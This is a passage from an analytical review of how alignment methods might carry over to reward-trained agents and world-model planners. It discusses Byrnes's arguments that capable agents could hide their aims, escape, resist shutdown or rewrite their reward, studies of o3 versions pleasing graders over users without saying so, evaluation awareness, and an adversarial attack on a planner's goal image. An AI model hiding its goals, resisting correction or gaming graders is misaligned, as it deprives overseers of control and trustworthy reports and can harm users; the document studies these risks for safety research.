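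Methods carried over most easily when they placed few requirements on the system. Preference learning needs only outputs that people can compare and a system that reinforcement learning can adjust. Both robots and chatbots meet those conditions. Circuit analysis depends on how a network is built, so it had to change when network designs changed.

Adapting earlier methods also took time. Researchers first used preference learning on language models in 2019, two years after the Atari experiments, and InstructGPT came three years after that. Circuit analysis reached transformers 21 months after *Zoom in*. If a new kind of AI became dangerous within a year or two of its first success, even a method that could be adapted to it might not be ready in time.

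### How far to trust the record

There are only five cases, and they are not independent. Leike worked on the preference experiments, the gridworlds and InstructGPT, and MIRI researchers helped design the gridworld with the absent supervisor. Much of the apparent pattern could come from the choices of a small group of people who knew one another.

People also remember successes more than failures, so a list of everything safety researchers proposed in 2016 would almost certainly have a worse record than these five cases. The gridworlds paper discusses many proposals that are now much less prominent, such as penalising an agent for its side effects. It also reports a reassuring result that language-model developers could not use. Unlike A2C, Rainbow was indifferent to the button in the shutdown test, because its algorithm values each move as if the agent could always carry out its best plan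 afterwards. InstructGPT's training used a policy-gradient algorithm, a type that lacks this property unless researchers modify it.

Even a line of research that survived may not have made much difference. Çağatan and Zhao point out that researchers found most known cases of reward hacking in leading language models after the fact, by probing the models. The gridworlds had described the problem years earlier, but people would probably have noticed it without them. The case for early work is stronger for preference learning, since Ouyang and colleagues call their work "a direct application" of it.

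The change from game-playing agents to chatbots was also fairly mild. It altered where a system's abilities came from and whether it used language, but both kinds of system were neural networks trained by gradient descent, usually with fixed weights after release. The record therefore provides little evidence about AI that keeps learning after release or does not use gradient descent.

The next change might also be a return from language models to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. Language made the last change easier because researchers could describe a gridworld in text, and because InstructGPT could already write before it was trained on human preferences. An agent that had learned nothing from human text would offer neither advantage.

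On the other hand, such a change would make some older work directly useful again, including the finding that Rainbow is indifferent to interruption. Brown and Young have already used small agents to study a question about language models, namely how several stages of training combine to shape a system's goals. They found that goals learned in an early stage can persist after later training on something else. The language-model work most at risk is the part with no counterpart in the earlier period, above all reading a model's chain of thought. Nobody could do that with an Atari agent, so there is no past example of the method surviving a move from language models back to other kinds of agents.

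## Agents that learn mainly by reinforcement

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, and Richard Sutton's, Oak Lab, want to move from language models back to agents trained by reward. Silver and Sutton have published a sketch of how people would steer such agents, but it does not explain what would stop a capable agent from manipulating the people meant to correct it. Language models have begun to show a related problem as developers train them with more reinforcement learning, so some research on either kind of system may help with the other.

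### One turn of the loop

AlphaZero, a program that Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. For each move in training it did the following:

1. It observed the position on the board.
2. It planned. A neural network gave each legal move a probability P(a) and estimated the value v of the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program then explored 800 lines of play, at each step picking the move with the highest Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Q(a) is the average value found so far after that move, N(a) is how often the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c sets how much it explores.
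3. It acted, favouring the moves it had explored most.
4. It received a reward z, which came only when the game ended: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. It updated the network by gradient descent, reducing (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a), where π(a) is the share of the search that went to each move.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search then tries them 200, 560 and 40 times. The search shares are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, so training raises the probability the network gives the second move and lowers the other two. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the program then won, which counts as 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the estimate. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

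AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to look ahead. Its successor MuZero learned a world model instead, as Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) notes. One part of MuZero turned the observation into a list of numbers, another predicted how an action would change that list and what reward would follow, and a third estimated the value. MuZero was trained only to predict rewards, values and moves, so the lists did not have to resemble a board. A researcher can see which actions MuZero considered, but it is much harder to tell what it predicted would happen.

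Both programs chose their moves using estimated values, because they had not yet received the reward. Relying on estimates hardly matters in chess, since the agent can correct them over millions of games and the rules define winning exactly. An agent that runs a company or looks after someone's health has no rules that define success exactly.

### What the two companies would add

Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe Ineffable's goal as a "superlearner" that works out everything from basic movement to new science through its own experience. It would have no pre-training or human examples to imitate, and would keep learning indefinitely "in a world built to teach it". Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, which co-led Ineffable's funding round.

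Their main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. They say that removing human games raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A player with a 1,300-point lead is expected to win 99.9% of games. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than the older program. In DeepMind's 2017 results, AlphaGo Master, which had the newer network design but started from human games, reached 4,858, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Doing without human data therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the improvement.

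Ineffable's hires suggest how it might extend this to other tasks. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning there, used AI to search for new learning algorithms in 2025, before most others had tried it. If Ineffable does the same, it may be impossible to predict which learning rule its agents will use, and some safety properties depend on the rule. In the 2017 gridworlds, for example, the A2C agent learned to disable its off-switch and the Rainbow agent did not.

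Oak Lab disagrees with Ineffable about simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Without a simulator to learn in, Oak Lab's agent would make some of its mistakes in the real world. The founders want a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Such low power use would matter to regulators, because proposals to control dangerous AI often rely on finding large data centres.

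Keen Technologies, the company Sutton left, has also worked on learning in real time. In 2025 its founder, John Carmack, showed a system that learned to play Atari games using a camera and a robotic joystick. Constantin quotes Sutton describing Oak Lab as "a slightly different path", so Keen and Oak Lab probably have more in common with each other than with Ineffable.

Ineffable's investors say little about safety beyond their trust in Silver. Lightspeed praises him for thinking carefully about the effects of his systems. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* says the firm "pushed hard on governance" and liked his answers, but does not report them. Sovereign AI, which invested public money, mentions no safety conditions in its announcement. Good character is an advantage in a founder, but outsiders cannot infer from it what reward the agent will have.

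Silver has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sutton is more dismissive of the risk. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether AIs were threatening anyone and answered, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes replies that Sutton predicts what future agents will be able to do, so he could just as well reason about what they will want.

### The plan in "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

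Silver and Sutton discuss agents' goals in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter released in 2025. They propose basing rewards on things that can be measured in the world, such as exam results, profit, energy use or heart rate. An agent rewarded on a single measure would have a single fixed purpose, so they propose that a neural network choose and combine measures to suit the user's request.

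Optimisation happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the current reward. At the upper level, users say how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network that calculates the reward. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of independent learning, and to "identify and correct any misalignment".

Their example is a user who asks the agent to improve their fitness. The reward might then depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. They give no formula, but suppose the network starts with this one for each day:

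reward = a × (steps in thousands) + b × (hours of sleep) − c × (resting heart rate above 60, in tens of beats)

With a, b and c all set to 1, a day with 8,000 steps, seven hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 70 gives a reward of 8 + 7 − 1 = 14. The agent could raise the reward by suggesting a walk after lunch.

Byrnes points out that the agent could also attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to sleep. If the shaker registers 40,000 steps and the user sleeps for ten hours, the reward is 40 + 10 − 1 = 49. The user complains, and the network sets a, the weight on steps, to zero. A day with seven hours of natural sleep now earns 7 − 1 = 6, but a day with ten hours of drugged sleep earns 10 − 1 = 9. If the network then removes sleep from the reward too, the easiest way to raise the reward is to give the user a drug that slows the heart.

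Adding more measures gives the network more choices, but Byrnes thinks every choice is bad. He calls a space of a hundred possible measures "a 100-dimensional snake pit", where moving around cleverly does not help. He also does not think it would help to make the user's satisfaction the only reward, because the agent could then do best by forcing the user to report being satisfied, or by changing the user so that they were satisfied.

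Silver was more hopeful on DeepMind's podcast. He discussed the thought experiment in which an AI covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible, and said that an agent that responded to human distress would change course once the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. His account works for an agent that cannot yet interfere with the distress signal, but Byrnes is worried about one that can.

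### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from such agents. He argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that developers will build them without knowing how to make them care about people, and will not notice the problem in time.

Developers now train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it does something wrong, change the reward or the environment, and try again. This is how they would fix a well-known agent that collected points in the boat-racing game Coast Runners by going round in circles while on fire. Byrnes expects the method to keep working, and making money, for quite a while.

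Training away bad behaviour stops working when an agent is good enough at planning to anticipate its programmers' intervention and plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off if they discover its aims could hide those aims or copy itself elsewhere. Developers might see earlier warnings, such as a clumsy attempt to conceal something, but they would train that behaviour away and believe they had solved the problem.

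Continual learning does not fix the method. When an agent tries a bad plan, the reward it receives will usually correct the value function afterwards. But the agent chose the plan using the old values, and if the plan was to escape or rewrite its own reward, there may be no later chance to correct it. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because they judge it by their present values, even though taking it would be very rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward. Although this is admirable in a person, it is alarming in an agent whose designers were relying on the reward to control it.

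Byrnes next explains why the agent's aims would be bad, beginning with how language models differ. A language model learns to predict human text, and the same training makes it produce human-like text. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model learns to write "a" there. Byrnes thinks this gives today's models a broadly human way of behaving, so when one seems nice, that is some evidence that it is.

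An agent trained by reward does not copy what it sees in this way. Byrnes imagines it watching a man queue for ice cream. The agent learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but it does not start wanting to queue unless it already wants ice cream. In the same way, it could learn exactly what makes people suffer without wanting to prevent it. Most people do care, because human brains find approval, friendship and other people's happiness rewarding in themselves. Nobody knows how to write that into a reward function.

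Byrnes therefore expects the agent to be indifferent to people, helping them while that serves its aims and turning on them when it no longer does. He says that without techniques not yet invented, one could be "all-but-certain" that a powerful agent's kindness was an act.

This confidence goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has built such an agent and the argument includes no experiments. The step about imitation is the most persuasive, because it follows from how the two kinds of system learn. The step about resisting correction is less certain, because Rainbow was indifferent to interruption, which shows that some algorithms do not reward resisting it. However, an agent that plans with a detailed model of the world might foresee a shutdown that Rainbow's algorithm ignored.

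Byrnes also discusses an obvious remedy, rewarding the agent only for short-term results. An agent trying to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to take over anything. But it would be bad at long projects, which are much of what Silver and Sutton hope to get from these agents.

### The best replies

According to one commenter on Byrnes's post, someone sympathetic to Silver might reply that the sketch is incomplete, but that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and developers will have time to work on it before any agent can do irreversible damage. The main disagreement is over whether developers will have that time. If abilities grow gradually and failures are visible, developers can learn from agents that are too weak to escape. But Byrnes expects the dangerous stage to arrive suddenly, and an agent that hides its failures would deprive developers of the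 evidence they need.

Another commenter argues that specification gaming would stop these agents from becoming powerful. AlphaZero succeeded in games whose rules left nothing to exploit. In messier work, an agent rewarded for papers that look right and code that passes its tests will not learn to do good research. Developers would have to solve much of the specification gaming problem to make the agent useful.

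Byrnes proposes a reward button in reply. An owner could ask an agent to earn $1 billion, then press the button only after the money had been in the bank long enough to check how it got there. The agent would get very few rewards, but he thinks any AI on the way to general intelligence will have to cope with that. The commenter objects that having people check the work removes most of the value of automating it. Byrnes replies that the owner checks only the result, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

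Byrnes makes the stronger argument in this exchange for work whose results people can check. But he does not think the button would produce good alignment research, because people are often convinced by wrong arguments about alignment, so the agent would learn to be convincing. Reward-trained agents could therefore become very profitable before anyone could trust them to help with their own safety.

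Another objection is that Byrnes focuses on the wrong failure. Early in training, an agent that tried to force people to praise it would fail and score badly, so it would probably learn to pursue some strange substitute for the reward instead. Byrnes replies that a good learner eventually finds the exceptions, just as AlphaZero can learn to sacrifice its queen after first learning that losing it is bad. The disagreement matters for research because a better reward would help with forced praise, while more varied training would help with substitute goals. Neither side expects the agent to end up caring about people by default.

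In the most constructive comment, the commenter notes that people generally don't want a drug that would make them feel they had achieved their goals. The commenter thinks this attachment to real outcomes came from evolution and culture, and concludes that an agent's concern for people would have to come from its design or from imitation, because its own reinforcement learning could not supply it. Byrnes disagrees about the mechanism. But if the commenter is right, Ineffable's decision not to use imitation removes one of the two ways to make its agents safe.

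### Would simulations or less human data help?

WIRED reported in April 2026 that Silver expects simulations to show how his agents treat weaker agents, and that one of his investors thinks using less human data may help with alignment.

Ineffable is well placed to run the simulations. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee its science team, worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to cooperate and compete in a capture-the-flag video game. Researchers could put one strong agent among several weak ones, set how much it would gain by exploiting them, and repeat the experiment thousands of times without hurting anyone.

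If the strong agent exploited the others, the researchers would have learned something important. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because an indifferent agent also cooperates when cooperation benefits it. The most useful trials would let the agent gain from exploiting others without being punished. Even then, an agent that didn't exploit the others might have learned that the designers of its world usually punish cruelty. It might also have learned to protect one kind of simulated creature without extending that protection to people, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

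Agents that have read nothing do have one advantage in such tests, which is that they start without the idea of a test. OpenAI says that language models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A sufficiently capable agent might still work out that someone had built its world, so simulations are better at showing that an agent is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

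The best argument for using less human data is that an agent would have fewer ready-made strategies for deceiving people. Language models are trained on many stories about deception and a good deal of writing about how developers train and test AI.

But such an agent would not need them to exploit a bad reward. The boat in Coast Runners and the gridworld agents that went back and forth over the same tile did so without having learned anything from human text. An agent that works with people will also have to learn about them eventually, and by then it will have formed its aims without the human-like starting point that Byrnes considers valuable. The investor's claim would be more convincing if someone trained similar agents with and without human text and found that those without it exploited flawed rewards less often.

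### Are language models heading the same way?

Byrnes drew his contrast in 2025, when he thought nearly all of a language model's abilities came from predicting text. Even then, he saw more callous behaviour in models trained with more reinforcement learning. The strongest evidence since then comes from the o3 study. Its shorter version is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

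Besides broken promises, Højmark and colleagues tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. In the invented documents for these tests, the grader preferred one style and users or developers preferred another. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided increasingly with the grader. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, so a general improvement in absorbing documents does not fully explain the shift.

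The effect was larger in models that had been rewarded for cheating. Changing what the documents said about the grader shifted the behaviour of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points in versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Models can also learn to cheat without instruction. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four "vulnerability games" with loopholes in their rules or scoring. Language models often learned to exploit these loopholes for reward.

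Some o3 versions wrote down their reasoning. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even ones, so it disregarded the request. In tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without written reasoning about graders. A person reading the chain of thought in those cases would have missed the motive.

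A commenter on the forum post by Højmark and colleagues objects that these versions of o3 had no safety training, and that company leaders with strict views on quotation marks are not very believable. Both points are fair. The study measures the effects of capability training alone, and a released model might behave better. As further evidence of the problem, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match.

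A plausible explanation for the trend is that a trick suited to one training environment earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward everywhere. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes the second strategy more likely to win, and explores this in a toy mathematical model. In the model, even a strategy that is very rare at the start can become dominant if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

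If this is right, it applies to Ineffable as well. An agent that has read nothing about graders is less likely to reason about them from the start. But Ineffable wants its agent to learn almost everything from experience, which probably requires a huge variety of simulated worlds, and that variety could lead the agent to reason about graders later.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seeking models are easier to defend against than classic schemers, partly because a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions and different copies don't share a goal. It also argues that they would still be an enormous danger once they are far more capable than people. An agent that learns throughout one long life has more reason to protect its future rewards, so it may not be easier to defend against than a schemer.

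Byrnes also thinks an agent could be just as dangerous without considering its reward. It might come to value high step counts, and the o3 test would not detect this because changing the agent's beliefs about the grader would not change its behavior. Language models are becoming more like RL-first agents in one part of the problem, the tendency to serve the grader, but they still have human-like habits from their training text and do much of their reasoning in words.

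### Which methods transfer

| Method | Agent trained in simulation, as Ineffable plans | Agent that keeps learning in the world, as Oak Lab plans |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on real tasks | Yes, and cheap to repeat | Yes, but the results expire |
| Reading written reasoning | No, unless the agent learns to think in a human language | No, with the same exception |
| Sparse decomposition | Probably, on saved copies | Probably, with frequent retraining |
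| Activation-to-English translation | No, as built | No, as built |
| Training on human preferences | Yes, but a capable agent could manipulate the raters | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Yes, by rewarding the fault | Yes, though the fault may change |
| Invented documents about the grader | No, the test needs rebuilding | No, the test needs rebuilding |

Researchers have already had some success looking inside one of these agents, AlphaZero. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its internal activity encoded many concepts that human players use, including material and king safety, although it had never seen a human game. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and taught some of them to four grandmasters. In chess, however, researchers can look for concepts that players have named over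 centuries, and nobody has a similar list for an agent's intentions towards people.

Rebuilding the o3 test for an RL-first agent would be harder. Researchers can use documents to change what a language model believes about its grader without rewarding it for anything. Most ways of teaching an RL-first agent about a grader would also change its rewards, so researchers could not tell whether a new belief or a new habit had changed its behavior. They might avoid this problem by letting two copies of an agent watch other agents earn rewards, with opposite rules for each copy, then putting both copies in the same situation. Each copy would learn what leads to reward without receiving any, like Byrnes's agent watching Ahmed in the queue.

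Restricting an agent's actions and monitoring it closely do not depend on language. One of Byrnes's commenters thinks many such controls would work even on an AI that learned continuously, partly because developers can reset its memory before it learns how to get past them. Resets suit a simulated agent, but Oak Lab's customers would lose some of what they were paying for, because each reset would erase what the agent had learned on the job.

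## World models and spatial reasoning

A world model learns to predict, so on its own it has no goal to pursue and no reward to game. It becomes an agent only when a developer adds a planner, which uses the predictions to choose actions. Yann LeCun of AMI Labs argues that people can make such an agent safe by writing its goals and limits into the planner. The main weakness in his argument is that the planner uses the model's predictions to check whether a plan stays within those limits, and experiments in 2026 found that planners often choose plans whose results the model predicts wrongly.

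### Three products with one name

World Labs and Odyssey build generators, which produce video or 3D scenes that a person can view or move through. Emulate's founders come from the DeepMind team behind Genie 3, so their company will probably build one too. A generator needs spatial reasoning, the ability to work out where things are in three dimensions and how they would look from another viewpoint. For example, if the camera turns away from a chair and back, the chair should still be there.

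AMI Labs builds latent predictors, which output a list of numbers that people cannot watch as video. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, lists simulators and video generators among the things world models should not be. LeCun objects to them as wasted effort, not on safety grounds.

Of the three products, only planning agents choose actions to pursue goals, and they can use either kind of model. Generators and predictors can still be wrong, and people can misuse them, for example to fake footage. Generators matter for safety mainly because agents will train inside them. Dina lists training robots and agents among generators' uses, and an agent that learns by reward in a faulty simulation can learn to exploit the fault.

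### How a JEPA learns

AMI's approach is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In an interview, LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun compares it to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule. A JEPA has to find a similarly useful summary for itself. V-JEPA 2 learned by repeating three steps: encode the visible part of a clip, predict the numbers for the hidden patches, and compare the guess with the target. The quantity that training reduces is

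‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where E is the encoder, x is the visible part of the clip, P is the predictor and m gives the positions of the hidden patches. Ē(y) is the target, which the averaged copy of the encoder computes from the whole clip y, and ‖ ‖₁ means adding up the absolute differences. If P guesses (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Nothing in this process marks one situation as better than another.

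### Planning as a search for low cost

When Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 to move robot arms towards a goal picture, the planner looked for the sequence of T actions that minimised

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here P is the predictor trained on robot video, s is the gripper's current position, z represents the current camera image, and z_g represents the goal picture. The planner draws several hundred random action sequences, predicts the result of each, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to z_g, and draws new sequences similar to them. After about ten rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

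The main comparison was with Octo, a model that learned by imitating robot demonstrations. Each figure averages two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | Octo, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 65% | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding | 75% | 15% | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place | 80% | 15% | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at pick-and-place than at grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes grasping. This may be partly chance, since twenty attempts is a small number, but only the pick-and-place tasks came with intermediate pictures, one showing the object in the gripper and one showing it near its destination. Without these pictures, the planner would have to look much further ahead, which would let prediction errors build up and exponentially increase the number of possible action sequences.

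Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's view that generating every pixel wastes computation, at least for controlling a robot.

V-JEPA 2's spatial reasoning was fragile. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer from a single camera which direction each command would move the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one reaching test, the action with the lowest predicted cost was in the right direction but covered only about half the correct distance. Frequent replanning can correct a small error like that, but it cannot undo damage the robot has already done.

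### LeCun's case for safety by construction

LeCun (2024) thinks this kind of planning can be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", according to his lecture slides. Developers make a language model behave by fine-tuning it on examples, but it may still misbehave in situations the examples did not cover. A planner checks every plan against the same cost function, even for tasks it was not trained on. Some terms of the cost function describe the task, and others are guardrails, which LeCun (2023) defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety".

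His 2026 slides show a task cost on the final predicted state and guardrail costs along the way. In symbols, the planner minimises

C_task(ŝ_T) + Σ C_guard(ŝₜ)

where ŝₜ is the state the model predicts at step t, and the sum covers every step. Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a pan to the table. The direct route has a task cost of 0 but passes close to a child, which adds a guardrail cost of 10. A longer route has a task cost of 1 and passes nobody. The planner takes the longer route because 1 is less than 10.

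This design has advantages over an agent trained by reward. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, and its designers could not simply tell it to seek the coin instead. Designers could give a planner a new goal by changing the picture, without retraining. LeCun also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, except to adjust the world model or the critic (a network that estimates future cost) when a plan does not turn out as predicted.

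But the guardrail applies to the predicted state, ŝₜ, not the actual one. If the model fails to predict that the child will run across the kitchen, the direct route has a total cost of 0 and the planner takes it, even though the guardrail term is unchanged.

Some harms are also much easier to specify than others. An engineer can use a sensor to keep a robot's grip below a set force, but no sensor measures whether an agent is misleading its user. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model used as a guardrail must predict social consequences as well as physical ones.

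### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes criticises an earlier, more ambitious version of the plan, set out in LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The paper describes an agent with a fixed "intrinsic cost", a single number measuring its discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. The suggested ingredients include pain, hunger (a low battery), curiosity and pleasure in human company. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, more than half of the paper's main text concerns the world model. The paper devotes a few phrases to what would make the agent kind.

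Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that several of these ingredients would work against human control. An agent that needs a charged battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it. Leaving out hunger and pain would not be enough, because an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell also has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

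He then considers how developers might write the kinder terms. They could pay people to rate video frames for how much joy, praise or pain they show, train a network to predict those ratings, and freeze it inside the agent. The network would probably give a very high score to a room full of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the agent for the drugs.

Better examples might rule out that scene, but the agent would still search for whatever scores best. Byrnes imagines it editing videos of happy people and finding that a certain texture produces very high scores. Freezing the network prevents anyone from tampering with it but also preserves its mistakes. The critic has the same weakness, since it must rate plans unlike any in its training, and the planner will favour those it wrongly rates as good.

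A commenter replied that the cost module would receive the world model's internal representation, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might help, but people would then have to label internal states they could not interpret. The representation would also change as the world model learned, so a fixed cost module could come to penalise different situations. A developer could prevent this by freezing the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did, but the agent might then be slow to recognise new kinds of danger.

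Part of this critique does not apply to today's planners. V-JEPA 2 gets a new goal image for each task and has no drives that last beyond it, and LeCun's 2026 slides show tasks and guardrails rather than hunger and pain. But his plans still include curiosity. He told Manyika that a system should take actions whose outcomes it is unsure of, so that it can correct its model. A cautious planner should avoid such actions. Developers could let the system explore in a simulator and require caution everywhere else, but then it would learn only from the simulator.

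Byrnes himself sees one advantage in the design. Its world model and critic are separate, so researchers know where each is stored and what it is for, even if they cannot read its contents. In a language model, predictions and preferences are mixed in the same weights.

### Attempts at an answer

The most detailed answer comes from another forum post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which proposes an "Altruism Controller". This module would track how much each plan is motivated by concern for people and how much by things like power and resources. If resources motivated a day's plan unusually strongly, the module would stop it and make the agent plan again. According to the post, the controller could fail or the agent could tamper with it, but training on human feedback offers no guarantee either. A commenter objected that they had no idea what code would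 implement the proposal. This seems decisive for now, because measuring concern for people requires the same missing definition as the original cost function.

LeCun's public answers on AI safety are about engineering in general. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him comparing AI safety to aircraft safety, which depends on careful design and regulation. He told Fortune that this year's rogue AI agents came from leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In Seoul he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks (金融界, 2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*). Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

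Better sandboxes would have helped in those incidents and would also help with planning agents. But none of this answers Byrnes's question of what to write in the cost function, and LeCun's April slides still contain no list of guardrail terms. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can state what they want, such as wings that stay attached, and measure whether a design achieves it.

### When more planning makes plans worse

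Few experiments are relevant to the safety of these planners, and most of those aim to make planners more reliable. The most informative comes from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by Tian, Wen and Li (2026). They ran the usual search with published world models and planners, and after every round they carried out the current best plan in a simulator.

On a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The share of the 148 problems solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner had found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point, but had replaced it with a failing one in 64 of those 122 (52%).

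The planner can exploit the model's errors without any intent to cheat, because it ranks plans by predicted cost, and a plan can rank highly either because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose the cost is the distance from the goal. One plan would end 2 units away, and the model predicts this correctly. Another would end 10 units away, but the model predicts 1. The planner picks the second plan, and the more plans it tries, the more likely it is to come across such an error.

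Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost at most 8%. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the loss on the Wall task from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

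The model's own outputs barely distinguished good plans from bad ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. The best of several standard tests for unusual predictions scored only 0.63.

Tian and colleagues found a fix that added at most about 3% to planning time. They trained a small network to infer the movement connecting two successive predicted states, then penalized plans whose movements did not match. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% after the full 30 rounds, and success with a different planner and model from 56% to 94%. Incorrect position labels in the training data caused part of the problem on Wall, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%.

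This is encouraging for LeCun because it shows that engineers can fix a serious fault without redesigning the system. But finding the fault required carrying out the plans, which is easy in a simulator but unacceptable if a plan might kill someone. The repair itself is also a learned network, so a stronger search might find errors in it too.

Related work suggests that longer tasks will be harder. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on planning error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. To address this, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of planning levels. For a trip to Paris, the upper level would plan to "get to the airport, take a plane", and lower levels would fill in the details. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites a two-level planner in which the search also exploited the upper level's errors.

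Some of these failures are harmless, such as when a planner stops moving because a model error makes staying put look best (*Stuck in Place*, 2026). Others have partial remedies. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), the planner searches over learned skills, which are closer to the model's training data than arbitrary actions are, and it reached more distant goals as a result.

None of these experiments tested a guardrail. Their planners minimised only distance from a goal, so it is an inference that a longer search would also find plans that wrongly appear to respect a safety limit. The inference is fairly strong because a planner would minimise a safety term in the same way as the distance term.

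### Misleading inputs and what the encoder represents

A planner can also fail because its picture of the goal is wrong. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how LeWorldModel, a small JEPA planner that LeCun features in his slides, pushes a T-shaped block into position. An attacker who knew the encoder's weights could reduce its success rate over 300 attempts from 87% to 32% by changing the goal image so slightly that people would hardly notice. Random noise of twice the size had almost no effect.

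LeWorldModel has a "surprise" score that compares what the model predicted with what it then observed. The score could not detect the altered goal picture, because the model never predicts the goal. The planner and its cost function worked as written, but towards a goal the attacker had chosen. The attack needs access to the weights, so it is a more immediate worry for models that anyone can download. An accidental flaw in a picture could in principle have a similar effect.

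Bhosikar and colleagues also found that moving the block by one pixel changed the encoder's representation of the scene about three times as much as moving the agent by one pixel. The planner therefore gives much more weight to the block's position than to the agent's, although nobody wrote that preference into the cost function. A guardrail based on the same representation could give too little weight to a person if the encoder had learned that people matter less than cups for predicting the scene.

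The block's position was also spread across much of the representation. It took 52 of about 101 active dimensions to capture 90% of the response to the block's movement, and the direction of that response changed as the block moved. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the response to small movements scored above 0.9 against the initial direction, but the response to a 32-pixel movement scored 0.28.

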